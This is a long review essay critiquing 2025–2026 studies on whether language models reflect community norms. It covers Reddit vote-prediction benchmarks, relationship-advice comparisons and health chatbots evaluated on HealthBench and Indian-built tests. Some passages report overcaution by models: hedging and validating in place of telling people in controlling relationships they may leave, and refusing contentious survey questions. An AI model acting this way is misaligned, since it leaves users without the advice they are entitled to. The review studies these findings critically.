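Reddit gives researchers only a comment's net score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. To estimate the missing numbers, Lin and Wei use the share of upvotes on the post as a whole. If *U* and *D* are a comment's upvotes and downvotes, *s* is its score and *r* is the post's share of upvotes, then

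*U* − *D* = *s* and *U* / (*U* + *D*) = *r*.

Suppose 90% of the votes on a post are upvotes, and four comments under it score 80, 16, 8 and 4. Solving the equations gives them 90, 18, 9 and 4.5 upvotes. The method then adds the same number of imaginary votes to every comment, so that small counts don't produce extreme results. If it adds ten votes to each, nine of them upvotes, the comments end up with 63%, 17%, 11% and 9% of all upvotes. Models have to predict these percentages in the distribution task.

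The estimate assumes that every comment under a post received the same mix of upvotes and downvotes. It therefore treats the two comments that scored 5 as identical, although one of them received almost as many downvotes as upvotes.

The mean entropy of 1.54 is also ambiguous, because an average question could have a clear favourite or an almost even split among three comments. Lin and Wei do not state the unit, but it must be bits, since the entropy of four options cannot exceed 1.39 in natural logarithms. An even four-way split would give 2 bits. The percentages in the example, which has a clear favourite, give 1.52 bits, and an even split among three comments would give 1.58.

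Lin and Wei argue for aligning models to communities because members of a community tend to share values. An entropy of 1.54 bits is weaker evidence against that premise than it appears, because members can upvote several comments. If everyone in a group liked all four comments equally, the entropy would be 2 bits even though nobody disagreed. Votes also depend on how many people saw each comment. To measure agreement, researchers would need to know how individual members voted.

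The distribution task has a related weakness. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest average error of all 17 models, but it gave the community's favourite the highest probability only 10% of the time. It probably predicted nearly even splits, which are rarely far wrong but don't show what a community prefers.

### Recognising a popular comment

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the simpler task of judging one comment at a time. They collected 75,000 comments posted in 15 subreddits between May 2016 and February 2017. Half scored in the top 5% for their subreddit, and half scored below the 70th percentile.

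The researchers report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Assuming that less toxic comments are more popular | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, best prompt | 0.57 |
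| DialogRPT, a model trained to predict Reddit scores in general | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, given the subreddit's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned and given the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

ModernBERT is a small encoder that classifies text instead of writing it. Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on a community's data, not just better prompts, to recognise what that community values. With plain prompts, the large models missed over 80% of the popular comments. GPT-4o tended to reject short, witty or profane comments that members had liked, and it dismissed gaming forums' inside jokes as irrelevant. In expert forums, it sometimes approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

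The prompt probably caused some of these misses. The prompt had models judge whether a comment was in the top 5% of its community by upvotes, but half of the test comments met that standard. A model that expected only 5% of them to qualify would answer yes far too rarely. Asking models to consider the community's values or to reason step by step cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points.

AUROC also puts prompted models at a disadvantage here, because they answered only yes or no while ModernBERT gave each comment a graded score. A model that says yes to 30% of popular comments and 6% of unpopular ones has an AUROC of (0.30 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.62, the same as GPT-4o's. If that model had instead rated each comment on a fine scale, and the ratings of the two groups formed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would have been about 0.77. Nobody knows whether GPT-4o would do that well, but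 its score is poor evidence that it is worse than ModernBERT at telling popular comments from unpopular ones.

Gemma offers a fairer comparison, since the researchers trained it to answer with a label too. However, they report that its F1 score, another measure of accuracy, was 0.49. Yes-or-no answers with an AUROC of 0.71 on evenly divided data would have an F1 of at least 0.59, so they may have scored Gemma on something finer-grained than its labels. Training on votes is still sensible for a community that has thousands of them, because small models are cheap to run. How much it improves on prompting remains uncertain.

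Describing the subreddit in the prompt raised the AUROC of prompted models by only 0.01 to 0.03. This may be because a short description leaves out much of what voters respond to. Spangher and colleagues found that the part of a preference that written criteria don't capture tends to grow as more people judge.

### Does each community need its own model?

Goyal and colleagues emphasise that local models consistently beat pooled ones, but for ModernBERT the difference was 0.01. That could easily be chance, since the local models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 across communities.

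Each local model trained on at most 4,000 comments, while the pooled model trained on up to 60,000. The local models matched the pooled model with a fifteenth of the data, which suggests that a community's own comments are more useful to train on than other communities' comments. But a developer who already has the pooled model would gain very little by training 15 separate ones.

Local training helped logistic regression more than it helped ModernBERT, raising logistic regression's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69. Logistic regression gives each feature of a comment one fixed weight, so a pooled version cannot treat the same feature as good in one forum and bad in another. But supportive and polite language predicted approval in advice forums and counted slightly against a comment in gaming forums, while talking about oneself helped in advice forums and hurt in science forums. ModernBERT can probably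 tell from a comment's subject what kind of forum it comes from and adjust, which would explain why it gained less.

The study is therefore good evidence that communities reward different things, but much weaker evidence that each community needs a separate model.

### Sounding like a community

*Handle with Care* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested whether models can simulate a community's reactions. Its benchmark, CARE, covers 2,166 news articles from 2020 about COVID-19 and 9,947 highly upvoted comments on them from 207 subreddits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one comment on each post. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of the real and simulated comments, and the researchers derived a positive, negative or neutral attitude from those labels.

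Giving the models information about the subreddit helped them reproduce its general profile, such as how negative its members usually were, but hardly helped them match its reactions to particular articles. The table shows how often a simulated comment had the same attitude as the community's real reaction.

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% | 59% |
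| Article and subreddit's name | 62% | 63% |
| Also its description, with instructions to reason step by step | 60% | 62% |

Wen and colleagues say that the gains "largely collapse" at this level. For attitude, this is partly because there was little room to improve. A tone picked at random would match 40% of the time, and even the most upvoted real comment matched only 68%. At 63%, a model has covered about four-fifths of the gap between the two. The models did worse at ranking articles by how favourably a community would react to them. Their correlation with the real order was at most 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the top comment.

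When the models were given a subreddit's description and reasoned step by step, they used sarcasm about as often as real commenters did, but they got no better at matching the exact tone of individual comments. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 22–23% of the models' comments under these conditions and 35–37% when the models weren't told the subreddit.

The researchers also warn that community information helps some subreddits and harms others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's tone improved for 88 subreddits and worsened for 88 between the simplest prompt and the fullest one. But each subreddit had only about 11 posts, so one changed result would move its score by about 9 percentage points. Chance alone could produce many of these gains and losses.

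A model can also sound too much like a community. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues (2026) adapted models to 112 subreddits concerned with urban well-being, dividing the users into communities in five ways. In all five cases, the more recognisable a model's community was, the less its text resembled what people really wrote. The models may have exaggerated each group's most distinctive habits.

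The CommunityBench writing task gives another reason not to mistake style for knowledge of norms. Lin and Wei told the model judges to consider only how well the writing matched a community's style and tone. The judges rated DeepSeek-R1 by far the best, although it was among the worst at picking the comment the community preferred. A chatbot that sounds local could easily mislead a clinic into thinking it knows local norms.

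### Advice to people in harmful relationships

A model may recognise what a community would condemn and still not give the advice its members would give. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' replies to 11,565 posts on the subreddit r/relationship_advice, dated October 2025 to January 2026, with the top-voted comment of reasonable length on each post. Van Nuenen chose models that were cheap to run instead of the leading ones: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, Ministral 8B and a version of DeepSeek-V3. Each model received only the text of the post.

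The main measure, the leave ratio, counts words such as "leave" and "divorce" and words such as "stay", "communicate" and "compromise":

leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words).

| Posts | Top Reddit comments | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.20–0.40 |
| 891 that all four models classed as involving harm | 0.64 | 0.39 on average |
| 153 on which at least 70% of comments used leave language | 0.87 | 0.34–0.57 |

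In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour, told her she did not need his permission to live her life, and advised her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano's reply described her frustration as understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

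Van Nuenen calls this pattern "recognition without authorization". The models used terms such as "gaslighting" about as often as people did, but rarely told anyone they could leave. Phrases that permitted or urged action outnumbered phrases that validated feelings by about five to one in Reddit comments, while validating phrases outnumbered action phrases by about four to one in the models' responses. Van Nuenen thinks safety training is a likely cause but acknowledges that the study cannot separate its effect from that of other kinds of training.

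Lack of knowledge is at most part of the explanation. When van Nuenen asked the models to reply as a commenter on the subreddit would, the gap in leave language shrank by 38%. DeepSeek began one reply with "DUMP HER". But the models' replies also leaned even more towards validation, and GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging.

The paper also argues that the models have a fixed ceiling on how directive they will be, because the gap was widest where commenters agreed most. The figures don't quite support this, because the models became more direct when the case was clearer. Their average leave ratio rose from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on the 153 posts, so it stayed at about half the Reddit figure. Van Nuenen also used the same leave words to select those posts and to measure the replies, which was bound to raise the Reddit figure.

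Counting words is a crude way to measure advice, since a reply that tells someone to communicate a decision to leave earns a point for staying. But two people compared 50 pairs of replies, and whenever both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which reply favoured leaving more. The overall contrast is probably real for these models, though leading models may behave differently.

The community has good reasons for its approach. Its members have read thousands of similar posts and can recognise surveillance or isolation as part of a pattern. People in controlling relationships have often been told that they are overreacting, and suggesting that they consider their partner's perspective repeats that message. If they know they deserve respect but do not feel allowed to act on it, hearing that they are allowed to leave is more useful than having their feelings validated.

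The case for caution is that commenters hear one side of a story and never learn what happened next. They can't check whether the person has money or somewhere to go, and leaving a violent partner without preparation can be dangerous. Voters on this subreddit also reward certainty. Controlling behaviour accounted for 28% of the posts with strong agreement but only 8% of all posts, so members may agree most when a story fits a familiar type, whether or not it is the most serious.

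Van Nuenen treats neither side as the standard of good advice. Some of the models' recommendations were unsuitable, which is a more serious fault than their failure to say "leave". Couples counselling assumes that the relationship will continue, and an open conversation could provoke a violent husband. A chatbot could avoid both errors without ordering the woman to leave. It could call the behaviour controlling, tell her that she is allowed to go, and ask whether she is safe and what she would need to leave.

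### Popularity and norms

Most of these tests measure popularity, so they have the same weaknesses as votes when used as evidence of norms. The unpopular group in VASTU is mostly ordinary comments. For example, a comment thanking a stranger for advice follows the forum's norms but will rarely reach the top 5%. A model trained on this contrast learns what makes a comment stand out, which may have little to do with what the forum expects of its members.

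The distinction matters in products that use votes. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI search tool Reddit Answers, found that the tool favoured comments already prominent in their threads. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of those the tool retrieved but only 0.53% of those it selected. An unpopular comment may break a norm, but it may also come from a minority within the community or have been posted late.

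Tests that use a community's written rules come closer to measuring its norms. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two recent models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. It used PluRule, a dataset that pairs each Reddit comment that broke a named rule with one from the same discussion that did not. The model must identify which rule, if any, a comment broke.

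The models were tested with the rules alone and with the rules plus the five most similar past cases from the same subreddit. The past cases generally helped Jev choose the right rule. They often made Laya more or less likely to report a violation without making it better at telling violations from acceptable comments. Jev's result suggests that a clinic should record decisions about particular chatbot answers as well as its general rules. But past decisions may reflect only the moderators' views, since users of the debate forum that Koshy and colleagues studied often disagreed with its moderators about particular comments.

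A stricter test would check whether a model can identify which feature of a comment the community objects to. Wynn and colleagues suggest that models need to infer whether a group would still have punished a message if it had lacked a given behaviour. Researchers could test this by changing one feature at a time, for example by removing a swear word from a rejected comment, and comparing how members and the model judge both versions. A model that had only learned the community's habits would probably do badly.

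### Communities outside Reddit

The results for Reddit may not apply to a clinic's patients, particularly those who speak a language other than English. Redditors choose their forums, usually write under pseudonyms and can leave when they dislike the norms. Patients may not be able to choose or leave their clinic, and they do not vote on one another's questions. CARE includes only English comments, and Lin and Wei say that multilingual communities need separate study.

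The age of the data also makes scores harder to interpret. Current models may have seen the old threads in training, so a high score could reflect memorization. A forum's norms may have changed a good deal since 2016, and a model could score low because its predictions match the present norms better than the past ones.

Some tests cover national cultures instead. *CRISP* (2026) introduces NormCompass, a set of 222 situations drawn from a dataset covering 19 cultures. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the relevant cultural norm and scores a model's response from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. Its scores agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 and 0.70, respectively). This is encouraging, but the method depends on the written norm being correct. If the norm is outdated or applies only to part of the population, GPT-5.6 Sol can apply it accurately and still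 give an inappropriate response a high score.

### When survey results depend on the question

Surveys avoid the problems of votes, but models' answers to them can change with details unrelated to values. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 rewordings of the instructions changed its answer. The answers typically varied by about 1.2 points on a 10-point scale. AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-focused model, would not answer at all when asked about national pride. Models are most likely to refuse questions about contentious subjects, which also best distinguish cultures.

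Rewording a question to avoid refusals can create new errors. AceGPT sometimes refused to answer the original question about how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. The new wording gave the least reliable answers of the ten questions. When they restored the original wording, the question became the sixth most reliable.

They judge reliability by the ratio

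(variation from random sampling + variation from rewording) / variation between models,

and treat a result above 1 as too noisy to interpret. This is a sensible warning for anyone ranking models, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a model matches a community. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.5 points and the differences between models are only 0.4, which gives a ratio of 1.25. If two communities differ by 3 points, the answers could still show clearly which one the model is closer to. A low ratio doesn't prove much either, because a model can give the same answer every time for reasons unrelated to culture.

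*GYROval* describes three conflicting findings about what happens when a model has to choose from fixed answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' choices looked more random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger signs of cultural alignment when models could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both formats. These studies used different models and questions, so their findings may not contradict each other.

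A clinic would learn more by giving its chatbot realistic patient questions, each worded several ways, and asking patients to judge the full replies. It should count refusals separately, because getting no answer is a different problem from getting one that offends the patient's family.

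## What does a good health answer look like to the community that needs it?

A good health answer is medically correct and suits both the place where the patient lives and what the patient cares about. Most tests of medical chatbots give one score for all of this, so a low score can mean that a chatbot gave bad advice, or only that its users live in a different country from the one the test was designed for.

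The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity in Mumbai, has this problem with Myna Bolo, its WhatsApp chatbot for questions about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot serves women from an underserved community, looks up answers in a collection of local information, and can pass a question to a human expert. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) tested it on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations.

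HealthBench pools the judgment of many doctors. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An automated grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is

score = points earned / total of all positive points.

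Suppose a question has criteria worth 8, 5 and 3 points. An answer that meets only the first and last scores 11/16, or 0.69. If the 5-point criterion is about American health insurance, a chatbot for people in Mumbai loses those points for leaving out something they don't need.

The researchers found 637 relevant questions and used the 330 that consisted of a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 and declined the other 86, mainly because they concerned places its collection didn't cover, such as Egypt or Germany, or needed specialist knowledge. The grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several highly. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers with a background in public or reproductive health, then read the answers to find out why.

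### Fish, a late period and a depressed mother

One HealthBench question asks which fish are safe to eat during pregnancy. Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury fish because mercury can harm a baby's developing brain. It named rohu, katla and pomfret, which are common in India, along with salmon, sardines and a little hilsa. It lost points because the criterion required a list of the fish with the most mercury, including shark, swordfish and marlin. Dey and colleagues object that these are largely fish from American markets.

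That objection would be fair against a list of safe fish, which is how the paper describes the criterion in one place, but it is weaker against a list of fish to avoid. Sharks and marlins live in the Indian Ocean too, and a pregnant woman who can buy them in Mumbai needs the warning. The best local answer would have kept the Indian fish and added any high-mercury ones sold nearby.

Another question comes from someone whose period is almost two weeks late. The chatbot, Myna Bolo, listed stress, weight changes, diet and exercise as possible causes, then pregnancy, and suggested a test "if there's a chance". The grader gave no credit because the answer did not explicitly recommend a test for someone who is sexually active. Dey and colleagues reply that the chatbot's wording serves the same purpose without presuming that the woman has had sex, which matters where sex before marriage carries stigma.

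They are probably right that the answer deserved credit. It names pregnancy as a possible cause and a test as the next step, so the grader may have applied a reasonable criterion too literally. But the two wordings don't mean the same thing to a user who has had little sex education and doesn't know whether there is a chance she is pregnant. The answer also puts pregnancy last and tells her not to worry too much. A chatbot could avoid both problems by suggesting a test to anyone whose period is this late, without mentioning sex.

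The most serious case involved a 28-year-old who had given birth two weeks earlier. She wrote that she felt depressed, cried every day and couldn't sleep well. She didn't know how to find therapy or whether she could see a doctor, and she asked for medicines, perhaps herbal, or a home remedy. Myna Bolo told her that it was normal to feel this way after having a baby. It suggested talking to family or a friend, drinking turmeric milk and chamomile tea, meditating, and seeing a doctor or therapist if the feelings did not go away. The HealthBench criterion required examples of prescription drugs, such as the antidepressant sertraline.

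Dey and colleagues make a good case against that criterion. The charity designed the chatbot not to suggest medication, and the name of a drug is little use to someone who has no doctor to prescribe it. She also asked for home remedies. But the answer is clinically thin by any standard, and its omissions have nothing to do with Indian culture. Low mood just after a birth is common and usually passes within about two weeks, so daily crying at two weeks is a reason to see someone now. The answer gives no time limit for seeking help and includes no question about whether she has thought of harming herself or the baby. It also leaves her to find a doctor alone, although the same chatbot offered to help find one for a user who asked about the cost of fertility treatment.

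The study shows that HealthBench contains criteria that are unfair to a local chatbot, but it discusses seven cases and doesn't count how many of Myna Bolo's low scores these criteria explain. Both reviewers were co-authors, two other co-authors work for the charity, and the charity checked the reviewers' conclusions. Independent doctors might have been more critical of the advice about depression.

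### Facts, circumstances and values

These cases combine three kinds of difference, and each calls for a different remedy. People may disagree about facts about the body or a treatment, and there the right answer is the same everywhere. Their circumstances may differ because laws, prices, foods and services vary, so the same medical facts lead to different advice. People who agree on the facts and circumstances may also have different values and so want different things.

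| Question | Difference | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which fish contain dangerous amounts of mercury? | Fact | Laboratory measurements and medical studies |
| Which fish can women in Mumbai buy? | Circumstance | Residents |
| Is breastfeeding in public legal, and what does a contraceptive coil cost? | Circumstance | Current law and prices, with residents reporting where practice differs |
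| Does daily crying two weeks after a birth call for an assessment? | Fact | Clinical evidence |
| Can the mother reach a doctor? | Circumstance | The mother and local health workers |
| How should a chatbot raise the possibility of pregnancy with an unmarried woman? | Value | The women who use the chatbot |
| Should the mother try therapy or medication first, if both are suitable? | Value | The mother herself |

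Community input is most useful for learning about local circumstances. Residents know, for example, whether government hospitals fit coils free of charge, as Myna Bolo told its user. They can also tell developers which mistaken beliefs are common enough for a chatbot to address, though a vote can't settle facts such as which fish contain mercury. On questions of values, users can reasonably agree on how a chatbot should raise an awkward subject, but a choice between suitable treatments belongs to the patient. Her neighbours' usual preference is at most a reason to ask whether she shares it.

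To measure how much circumstances matter when a test moves to another country, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations, with 1,022 criteria, for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. GPT-5.5 drafted changes and cited sources for them, a specialist accepted, rewrote or rejected each one, and two other doctors reviewed the result. They replaced foreign ambulance numbers, blood-pressure guidelines and drugs with Japanese ones. Sometimes a substitution was not enough. For example, one criterion penalised a statement about a cough syrup's ingredients that is true of the Japanese product, so changing only the product's name would have made the criterion wrong.

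The researchers then graded answers from 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work, so adapting the criteria probably changed about one in ten of these verdicts. The ranking of the models changed less, with about 91% of pairs staying in the same order. A translated test could therefore be enough for a developer choosing between models, but a clinic checking particular answers would need the adapted criteria.

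*Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) classed 4,106 of HealthBench's 5,000 scenarios as applicable to Japan but found the scoring criteria much less transferable. Both Japanese projects focused mainly on the health system, which doctors know well. Hisada and colleagues did not ask patients what they wanted from an answer, so their version provides little evidence about differences in values.

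Missing information about circumstances also seems to divide doctors. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases where at least two of them judged whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that consistently strict or lenient doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, which would raise a 20% chance of a split to 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained. Test writers could still easily add some of the missing context, such as where a patient lives and what care she can get.

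### A test built from Indian questions

The Samiksha project started with what people in India want to know, rather than adapting a foreign test and keeping its questions. Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work, built the test between June and August 2025 (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*).

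The researchers first interviewed five civil-society groups that work in healthcare, four of which already had chatbots. The groups described what people ask and what makes an answer useful. From these descriptions, the researchers drew eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, plus a catch-all category. Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions on these topics.

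Many of the questions describe a dilemma at home. Someone with diabetes is tired of tablets and asks how to manage without them. Another person has heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. A third says the older women at home believe newborns should be breastfed immediately, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Hamna and colleagues present this as a conflict between elders' authority and hospital protocol. It is also a factual question, and the older women are generally right, since the World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour of birth. The doctors may have had a reason to wait for a particular mother or baby, but a chatbot that always sided with the hospital would often give the wrong answer.

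Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company, answered the questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and explained their ratings in voice notes. They also compared answers in pairs. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M then judged the answers in the same way.

People and both model judges rated Llama lowest. People rated Qwen3 highest, while GPT-4o rated Sarvam-M highest. Sarvam-M also rated Qwen3 highest, above its own answers. On individual answers, however, the model judges' scores correlated at only about 0.13 with people's, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's scores. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other. The model judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people's ratings varied about four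 times as much relative to their average.

Some of the gap could come from the people, because inconsistent ratings lower any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of people × reliability of model judge).

Hamna and colleagues don't report how closely the raters agreed with one another. Suppose the human raters' reliability was only 0.3 and the model judge's was 0.9. A true correlation of 0.25 between them would then appear as 0.13, so their agreement would be weak even if the human raters were very inconsistent. Newer judges may do better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the CRISP study when it had the relevant cultural norm in writing. A clinic should still compare a model judge's ratings with those of its own patients before relying on it.

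### Who spoke for whom

The 15 people who wrote Samiksha's questions were aged 19 to 36, all regularly used chatbots, and 14 had been to university. The civil-society groups, by contrast, often work with poor or rural people whose views rarely reach developers. A young graduate can write a realistic question about an elderly father who won't give up salty snacks, but her father might ask something else. The groups told the researchers that their own observations were no substitute for input from users.

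The raters also had no medical training. They had to judge from general knowledge whether an answer seemed correct, and they said this was hard. Hamna and colleagues still conclude that people penalised subtle factual errors that the model judges missed. That doesn't follow unless doctors have checked the answers. One question asks whether papaya leaves help with dengue, and a rater who believed they cure it might mark down an accurate reply. The researchers sensibly recommend separate criteria for experts to judge accuracy and safety. Lay raters are better judges of whether they understood an answer and could act on it.

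Local advice influenced the questions more than the scoring. The groups wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, reassure people without diagnosing them, and take account of their families. The researchers condensed this advice into four criteria that would suit a chatbot anywhere, none of which concerns family or culture. They also tested only single replies, so they couldn't see how a chatbot uses the details it asks for.

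The groups did not all want the same thing either. One favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic answer that sends the person to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. How warmly to reassure someone is a question of values, but a kind tone shouldn't change the facts an answer gives about whether a medicine is likely to work. The groups also reported that patients and carers preferred longer answers than community health workers did. In Mumbai, Dey and colleagues had found that users preferred brief answers with clear next steps. These findings don't support a single rule on length for India, so developers will have to test it with their own users.

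Comparing a model's answers with doctors' answers avoids the problem of lay raters but leaves out patients. In *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy*, Vissamsetty, Bhanusree and colleagues (2026) compared three chatbots' answers to 17 pregnancy questions, some about common Indian myths, with answers from four doctors. The highest average similarity was 0.206, where 1 means almost identical in meaning. They conclude that the chatbots' answers were culturally sensitive, but they measured only readability and similarity to the doctors' answers.

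None of these Indian studies followed users to see what they did after reading an answer. One civil-society group told Samiksha's researchers that its chatbot was never widely used because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. To find out whether local answers improve health, researchers would need to compare people with and without access to a chatbot, for example by counting how many depressed mothers in each group receive treatment.

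### Can a model supply the missing perspectives?

Consulting people takes time, so some researchers have tried to get a range of views on health from the model itself. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with material from existing surveys, polls and moral scenarios. A language model selected the material about health. People checked a tenth of the selection and judged that 80% of that sample was about health.

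The 18,846 items cover the three forms of pluralistic alignment. In the Overton test, a model responds to a situation such as refusing a vaccination, and a second model checks how many of the relevant values the response covers, including health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. The steerable test checks whether a model can take a given perspective, and the distributional test checks whether it can match public opinion, for example on whether a parent should enforce a diet on an overweight 12-year-old who refuses to lose weight.

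Covering more values does not always make a health answer better. One of the Overton situations is "donating a kidney when i have only one". The answer that covers more values mentions access to healthcare, religious taboos and respect for other perspectives. But a person with only one kidney would lose all kidney function by donating it, whatever their values.

The simplest method, an instruction to reflect diverse values, did best on the Overton test. With it, the eight models covered 23–41% of the listed values, compared with 15–25% when they used small community models, the design that Feng and colleagues introduced. Those small models were trained on political news and social media, so they may have had little to add about health. Answer length also affected the scores, since longer answers tend to mention more values. ChatGPT averaged 12 sentences with the instruction and 5 with the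 community models.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called EthosAgents on VITAL. EthosAgents replaces the community models with invented people. For each situation, the model DeepSeek-R1 makes up six personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One is a "Public Health Steward" who follows utilitarianism and wants to reduce harm to the population. A second model writes a comment for each persona, and the main model combines the comments.

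The method covered more values than an uninstructed model in five of seven cases, but Zhong and colleagues left out the instruction that had done so well in VITAL. The table adds those results.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction to reflect diverse values | Six personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 42.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
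| Llama-3-8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 30.2% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 21.1% |

The instruction beat the personas for four of the seven models. The personas' large gain for Qwen2.5-14B is uncertain because the paper reports 25.5% elsewhere for what seems to be the same test. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single persona raised coverage to 38.0%, so nearly half of the improvement came without using more than one view. EthosAgents did better on the other two tests, with the highest steerable accuracy for almost every model and the closest match to people's opinions. Two of the co-authors served as the human judges in a separate comparison of 100 pairs of answers.

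Invented personas can remind a developer of an argument, but they don't show whether any patient holds the view, or how many do. Personas built from ethical theories may also miss practical problems. After their interviews, Samiksha's researchers drew up example questions, including one from a woman who can't speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything. This lack of privacy would change what counts as safe advice on contraception. Developers could use personas to prepare questions, but they would still need to consult real people.

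### The values in a clinical model's advice

Sometimes two treatments are medically reasonable and the choice depends on what matters most. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 such cases to test which priorities models' recommendations reflect. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Each option promotes some of four values and violates others: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Twenty-five doctors in the United States chose an option in every case, and each of 12 models answered every case ten times.

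In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had more than 70% support among the doctors. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent where the doctors disagreed.

The risk with a consistent model is that its advice leans the same way for everyone who uses it. A patient may hear a different opinion from a second doctor, but probably not from asking the same model again. Consistency is not a fault in itself, though, since patients would gain nothing from advice that changed at random.

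To estimate priorities, the researchers scored each option +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a weight *w* for each value:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = Σ *w* × (score of option 1 − score of option 2),

where P is the proportion of choices for option 1. Suppose option 1 promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, option 2 does the reverse, and the weights are 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for beneficence. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so the predicted share choosing option 1 is 65%. A further calculation turns the four weights into percentages that add up to 100.

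Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight in the doctors' combined choices, but only 6–13% in those of GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The cases state what the patient or their representative wants, so this suggests that these four models were more willing than the doctors to recommend something else. The other eight models fell within the range of individual doctors. The ranking of values is less reliable than the comparison with doctors. When other doctors relabelled the cases, the top value changed for half of the models, but the models furthest from the doctors were mostly the same.

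Even routine assessments can involve such priorities. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models compare blood-sugar records from simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Comparing such records may require deciding whether a few dangerous lows are worse than many moderate highs.

American doctors are also a narrow reference group, particularly as most of the 25 came through academic medical centres. *Physician End of Life Preferences Expose Stark Differences* describes a study of doctors in five countries, who were more accepting of assisted dying where it was legal. The law may have influenced the doctors, or both may reflect the wider society's values.

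Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, proposes a much broader comparison. The project would record how professionals and lay people make clinical decisions and how they think people should make them. His earlier study of triage, *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024), argued that such preferences have no single gold standard. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that the project aims to compare models' decisions with those people make in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, and to test whether developers can adjust models to local clinical values. Such data could improve a model's starting point for a community, but a clinic can't learn from it what an individual patient wants.

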